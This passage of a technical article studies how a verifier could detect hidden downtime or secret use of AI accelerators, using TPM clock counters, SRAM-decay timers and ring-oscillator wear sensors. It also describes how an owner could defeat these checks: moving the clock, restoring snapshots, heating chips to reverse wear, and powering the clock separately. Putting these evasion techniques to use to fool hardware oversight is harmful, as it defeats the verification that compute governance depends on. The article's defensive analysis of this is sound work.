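With shorter uptimes, the verifier also needs the boot count. Suppose the two uptimes, read 24 hours apart, are 2 and 23 hours. Subtracting them again gives three missing hours, but if the boot count has risen by one, the machine has been running for the last 23 hours and was off for at most one hour.

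To add up time off across several restarts, the verifier needs a count that survives them. The TPM's Clock value is one, since tpm2-tools describes it as the total time the TPM has had power since somebody last cleared it. If Clock has grown by 21 hours in a day, the two counters in the same report help to explain the gap:

| Change between the two reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The reset count rose | The machine was off for part of the day |
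| Only the restart count rose | The machine slept or hibernated |
| Neither count rose | The clock ran slow, or a hypervisor paused a software TPM |

TCG notes that two reports signed with the same key show how many resets or restarts happened between them, even when the TPM disguises the true counts. The number matters because Clock can lose up to 70 minutes of time it has already counted whenever power is cut without an orderly shutdown. If Clock has fallen three hours behind real time, one such cut could mean the device was off for only 1 hour 50 minutes. Three cuts could account for the whole gap, even if the power came back within seconds each time.

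The owner can also move Clock forward after an outage, which makes the gap look too small. The reset count still shows that the machine restarted. The TPM's separate Time value starts from zero at power-on, as in Android's TPM code, so it shows when the power came back.

For example, suppose the last report before an outage arrives at 10:00 and the next arrives at 14:00 with a Time value of 30 minutes. The TPM's power returned at 13:30, so the outage lasted at most three and a half hours. But it could have lasted only a minute, because the second report doesn't show when it began. More frequent reports would narrow the range.

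They would also help distinguish a slow clock from an interruption. The specification allows a TPM's clock to run up to 15% slow, so a 12.5% loss is possible without any pause. A clock that slow loses seven and a half minutes every hour, whereas a pause removes the whole three hours at once.

A restored snapshot can leave a different sign, a drop in uptime without a restart, which cannot happen on a normal machine. If a virtual machine reports an uptime of 124 hours on Tuesday and its owner then loads Monday's snapshot, the next report may show 100 hours with an unchanged boot count. The owner can prevent the drop by correcting the clock, and a verifier who keeps only the latest report would miss it.

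### Innocent gaps

Many gaps have ordinary causes, such as software updates, repairs and power failures. If each of 10,000 chips restarts once a month, the verifier will see more than 300 restarts a day. The verifier can compare these restarts with the owner's maintenance records, but the owner writes those records and can schedule an illicit repair during announced maintenance.

TCG's signed reports also include a version number for the TPM's own firmware. If that number changes during a gap, a firmware update becomes a more likely explanation, though the owner may have done other work then too.

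Cloud providers also migrate running virtual machines between servers. Amsden explains that this can take long enough for the virtual machine's clock to fall behind, and that the new server's counter may run at a different rate. A short gap followed by a lasting change in skew is therefore as consistent with migration as with a replaced oscillator, so the verifier would have to check which physical machine signed each report.

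A gap in clock data doesn't show what happened to the chip during it. In three hours, someone could replace an oscillator, drive the chip to another city, or just install a software update. A gap in a server's clock doesn't even prove that its accelerator was off, because the owner could have run the accelerator in another server.

### Estimating time off from decaying memory

A chip without a battery can estimate how long it was off by measuring how much of its memory has decayed. *TARDIS* (Rahmati, Salajegheh et al., 2012) proposed this for smartcards and similar devices, which have power only while a card reader supplies it. Without such an estimate, a card cannot measure the time between guesses at its key, so an attacker can make thousands of them.

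The method uses SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Each cell keeps its 1 or 0 until the supply voltage falls below a minimum that varies from cell to cell.

1. While the device has power, its software fills a block of memory with ones and records the temperature.
2. When the power fails, a capacitor, which stores a small electric charge, keeps the voltage up for a while. In the tests, the first cells lost their contents at about 150 millivolts and the last at about 50.
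3. When the power returns, the software counts the zeros. Fully decayed memory contains about half zeros and half ones, because about half of the cells settle at 1 anyway.
4. If some cells have decayed but not all, the software looks up the time off in a table of decay levels and temperatures.

Outside that middle stage, the device can tell only that the outage was shorter or longer than a certain limit. A larger capacitor extends both limits. These are the estimates for a microcontroller with 256 bytes of memory at 26.5 °C:

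| Capacitor | First cells decay after | Last cells decay after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 µF | 2 min 55 s | 3 min 45 s |
| 100 µF | 19 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 µF | 3 h 15 min | 5 h 53 min |
| 10,000 µF | 40 hours | More than 54 hours |

Rahmati and colleagues calculated these times from how quickly the voltage fell. They say elsewhere that the timer can exceed two hours with a 100 µF capacitor, but their table gives 33 minutes. With 1,000 µF, a three-hour outage would leave every cell intact. If the times grow in proportion to the capacitor's size, about 700 µF would cover outages of roughly 2¼ to 4 hours.

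Warming the chip from 28 to 50 °C shortened the decay time by about 80%, so 36 minutes without power at 50 °C would cause as much decay as three hours at 28 °C. The software measures the temperature when the device starts, so an owner can heat or cool the chip while it is off and restore the original temperature before switching it on. Rahmati and colleagues suggest a fuse that changes permanently when the chip gets too hot, but this would not detect cooling, which slows the decay and makes an outage seem shorter.

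The decay time also depends on the rest of the device. On five complete wireless tags with 10 µF capacitors, the memory decayed fully in about 12 seconds, compared with nearly four minutes in the simpler test circuit. The tags' chip had more memory, and larger memories drain a capacitor faster. An accelerator has many megabytes of on-chip memory, so its maker would probably have to add a small, separate block of memory with its own capacitor.

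A later design by Hester, Tobias and Rahmati measures decay either in SRAM or in a dedicated capacitor. If a capacitor of size C discharges through a constant resistance R, and its voltage falls from V₀ to V, the time off is

RC × ln(V₀/V)

In practice, the resistance also depends on temperature. The timekeepers worked through power failures of up to 45 seconds, which is useful for sensors that keep losing power but too short for an accelerator that is off for hours.

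### Detecting use during a declared shutdown

An owner might also declare a chip to be in storage while using it on a machine that the verifier never sees. Wear may reveal this, because transistors slow down with use. A chip can contain two identical ring oscillators (the loops of logic gates that the *Redshift* attack disturbed), one that runs whenever the chip is on and one that runs only during measurements. If their frequencies are f_worn and f_fresh, the two signals return to the same alignment once every

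f_fresh / (f_fresh − f_worn)

cycles of the fresh oscillator. A slowdown of 1% gives 100 cycles and a slowdown of 1.1% gives 91, so a small amount of extra wear visibly changes the count. Both oscillators are on the same chip, so a change in its temperature during the measurement affects them similarly and mostly cancels out.

*Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs* (Zhang and Tehranipoor, 2014) proposes a ring-oscillator sensor to identify used chips that dealers sell as new. It also proposes a sensor in which a counter can permanently store the chip's hours of use in antifuses, which are connections that a chip can create but not remove.

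*An In-Depth Study of Ring Oscillator Reliability under Accelerated Degradation and Annealing* (Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly such sensors wear on a test chip. One type, designed to wear quickly, slowed by about 0.2% after 50 minutes at the normal voltage. This suggests that a good sensor could detect the first hour of a new chip's use.

Later hours are much harder to detect because the slowdown is proportional to tⁿ, where t is the time in use and n is well below 1. At 2.4 volts, far above the normal 0.9, ordinary ring oscillators slowed by about 5% after 0.06 seconds and 40% after 3,000 seconds. The time was 50,000 times as long but the slowdown only eight times as large, so

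n = ln 8 / ln 50,000 ≈ 0.19

If the same exponent applied in normal use, a chip that had run for nine months would have 3^0.19 ≈ 1.23 times the wear of one that had run for three months. A verifier might therefore notice six months of secret use. But three more hours after a year of use would increase the wear by only 0.0065%, far less than the uncertainty from temperature and from transistors partially recovering when idle.

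An owner can also reverse the wear with heat. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues heated unpowered oscillators to as much as 325 °C for up to 10,000 seconds and removed more than 95% of the slowdown in ordinary ones. For lightly worn oscillators, temperatures above 150 °C were enough. The fast-wearing type could recover fully after light wear, but recovered at most about 30% after the heaviest wear.

One way to detect heating is to add oscillators that the manufacturer has deliberately worn out. These recover slowly over the chip's life, and heating makes them recover faster than expected. The verifier then knows that somebody heated the chip, but can no longer tell how long it ran. Soldering may also trigger this alarm, so an alarm could mean that someone removed the chip from its board, or only that a technician made a repair.

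The fresh oscillator is another weak point, because an owner can erase the difference between the two oscillators by deliberately wearing out the fresh one. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues therefore measure each chip's oscillators at the factory instead of keeping a fresh reference on the chip.

None of these experiments used an AI accelerator. The TARDIS tests used microcontrollers with at most 8 kilobytes of memory, and the 2024 ageing tests used a purpose-built 28 nm chip. *Degradation Measurement and Modelling under Ageing in a 16 nm FinFET FPGA* comes closer to accelerator hardware. It reports a test of ring oscillators on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The test stressed the oscillators 99.7% of the time and measured them during the remaining 0.3%. An accelerator's maker would still need to learn how its own chips age under real workloads and temperatures.

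### Keeping the clock powered

If the clock has its own power connection, an owner can work on the board without leaving a gap in the clock data by attaching a laboratory power supply to the clock before disconnecting everything else. The owner must also keep the oscillator running and block any reset signal. This is easiest when the clock is a separate chip, because its connections are exposed on the circuit board. If the verifier relies on the server's clock, the owner may only have to leave the server on and cut power to the accelerator.

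If someone keeps a server's TPM powered while the server restarts, the TPM still holds its record of the software loaded before the outage. The server adds to that record when it starts again, so the next signed report will not match a normal start.

Rahmati and colleagues warn of a similar attack on decaying memory. An attacker could hold the voltage too low for the device to start but high enough to preserve the memory, which would freeze the estimate of how long the device was off. They expected this to be difficult with wireless cards, whose voltage varies with their distance from the reader, but an accelerator's owner could connect an adjustable supply directly to the board.

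A manufacturer could make an outage harder to hide by putting the clock, its oscillator and its power connections inside the accelerator's package. The clock circuit could also monitor the accelerator's main supply and permanently record each interruption, so that keeping the clock running would no longer hide an outage. The owner could respond by powering the monitored connection as well, so the sensor should be close to the circuits that do the computing. A battery inside a sealed enclosure, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, would let the alarms work while the rest of the chip is off. The alarms need this protection because heating an unpowered FPGA can make its attack detectors less accurate, as Esmaeilian, Beroulle and Hély (2025) found in *On Power-Off Temperature Attacks Potential Against Security Sensors*.

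Frequent challenges to the accelerator limit this attack without new hardware. If the accelerator must sign each answer with its own key, a clock that keeps running elsewhere on the board cannot be used to produce valid answers. If challenges arrive unpredictably, every ten minutes on average, an accelerator switched off for three hours would miss about 18 of them.
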